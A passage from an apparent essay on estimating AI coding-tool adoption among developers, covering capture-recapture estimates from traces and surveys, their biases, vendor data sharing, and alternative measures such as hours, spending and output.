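number of users = 400 × 850 / 380 ≈ 895

| | Reports use | Doesn't report use | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves traces | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Leaves no traces | 470 | about 25 (estimated) | about 495 |
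| All users | 850 | about 45 | about 895 |

The two measures together find 870 users, and the formula adds about 25 whom both missed. Chance alone would move the estimate by about 15 in either direction.

The calculation assumes *independence*, meaning that users who leave traces are as likely as other users to report their use. Heavy users probably break this assumption, because they make more commits that can carry a mark and are less likely to forget or deny that they use AI. The survey then looks more complete among people with traces than it is among all users, and the estimate comes out too low.

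Suppose there are really 942 users. Of the 400 heavy users, 90% leave traces and 96% report use. Of the 542 light users, about 7% leave traces and 86% report use. The investigator would again count 400 with traces, 850 who report use and 380 with both, and would again estimate 895 users, which is 47 too low. The counts alone establish only that between 870 and 1,000 of the developers use AI. The estimate of 895 also assumes that, among users, leaving traces is independent of reporting use.

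An investigator who could tell heavy users from light ones could get the right total by estimating each group separately. Splitting by field or by number of public commits would remove some of the error, since both are probably related to heavy use.

Mistakes in matching people can distort the estimate more. If 38 of the 380 developers in both groups use different names in the survey and in their commits, the investigator will find only 342 matches and estimate 994 users. False traces also raise the estimate. If 10 of the 20 people with traces who denied using AI were telling the truth, the correct estimate would be 872. The method therefore needs a survey whose respondents agree to give their account names, and a careful check of each trace.

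Khosravani and Mockus report that, over the same months, a search of commits found 7,102 projects using Claude Code and a search of pull requests found 1,915, with roughly 1,490 in both. The formula gives about 9,100 projects, compared with about 7,500 that at least one search found. Even 9,100 is probably too low, because neither search can detect an agent's work that people commit under their own names with no signature.

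With Codex the formula fails in the opposite direction. Pull requests identify 84,704 projects and commits only a couple of hundred, with 37 in both, which would imply hundreds of thousands of projects. But the overlap is tiny because Codex's work usually shows up in either pull requests or commits and not both, regardless of how many people use it.

### Access to vendors' records

With a third list, an analyst could estimate how strongly pairs of lists depend on each other. The AI companies' own records of who uses their tools are the obvious candidate. Demirer and colleagues needed GitHub's internal records to measure how much public traces miss.

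Outsiders mostly see the percentages that companies choose to publish. A statistical agency could instead ask every large vendor for the same few counts, such as the number of work accounts that used a coding agent in a given week. To avoid counting people twice, the vendors could scramble each work email address in the same way, so that the agency could match accounts without learning whose they were. If one vendor has 500 users at a firm and another has 400, the firm could have anywhere from 500 to 900 users. If 250 scrambled addresses match, it has 650.

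The overlap matters a great deal because many firms on Ramp pay more than one vendor. But vendors keep their customer numbers secret and have little reason to share them. Some would probably cooperate only if the law required it, and the agency would have to protect the data as strictly as it protects tax records. The counts would still omit the use of open models on programmers' own machines.

### Users, time, spending or output

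Layton's complaint that nobody knew what the kernel's tags were for also applies to other adoption figures. People who prefer different measures are often trying to answer different questions.

| Measure | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How far has AI spread, and who is without it? | Whether they use it for much |
| Hours, or share of tasks | How much of the job has changed? | Whether the work got better or faster |
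| Spending | What will buyers pay, and can that support the industry's investment? | Free tools, and subscriptions nobody uses |
| Finished output | Do customers get more or better software? | How much of the change is due to AI |

Counting users is the easiest measure to repeat across countries and years, and it's the right one for an official worried that small firms or some regions are missing out. It is becoming less informative among professional programmers. If 90% of them already use agents weekly, that share can rise by only ten points, however much their work changes.

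The share of tasks done with AI is a better guide to what happens to jobs, and it could still rise. Hours are harder to interpret because an agent can run for hours while its user does something else, so a survey should ask separately about the person's working time and the agent's running time.

Economists interested in growth have the strongest case for measuring finished output, because it is closest to what people value. It is also the hardest to connect to AI. Releases and app downloads change for many reasons and miss companies' internal software. Measuring finished output well would take a design like the one at the firm with the doubling target, using company records of what each team shipped and when it adopted the tools. The design would need to be repeated across many firms, without relying on those that volunteered because AI was going well for them.
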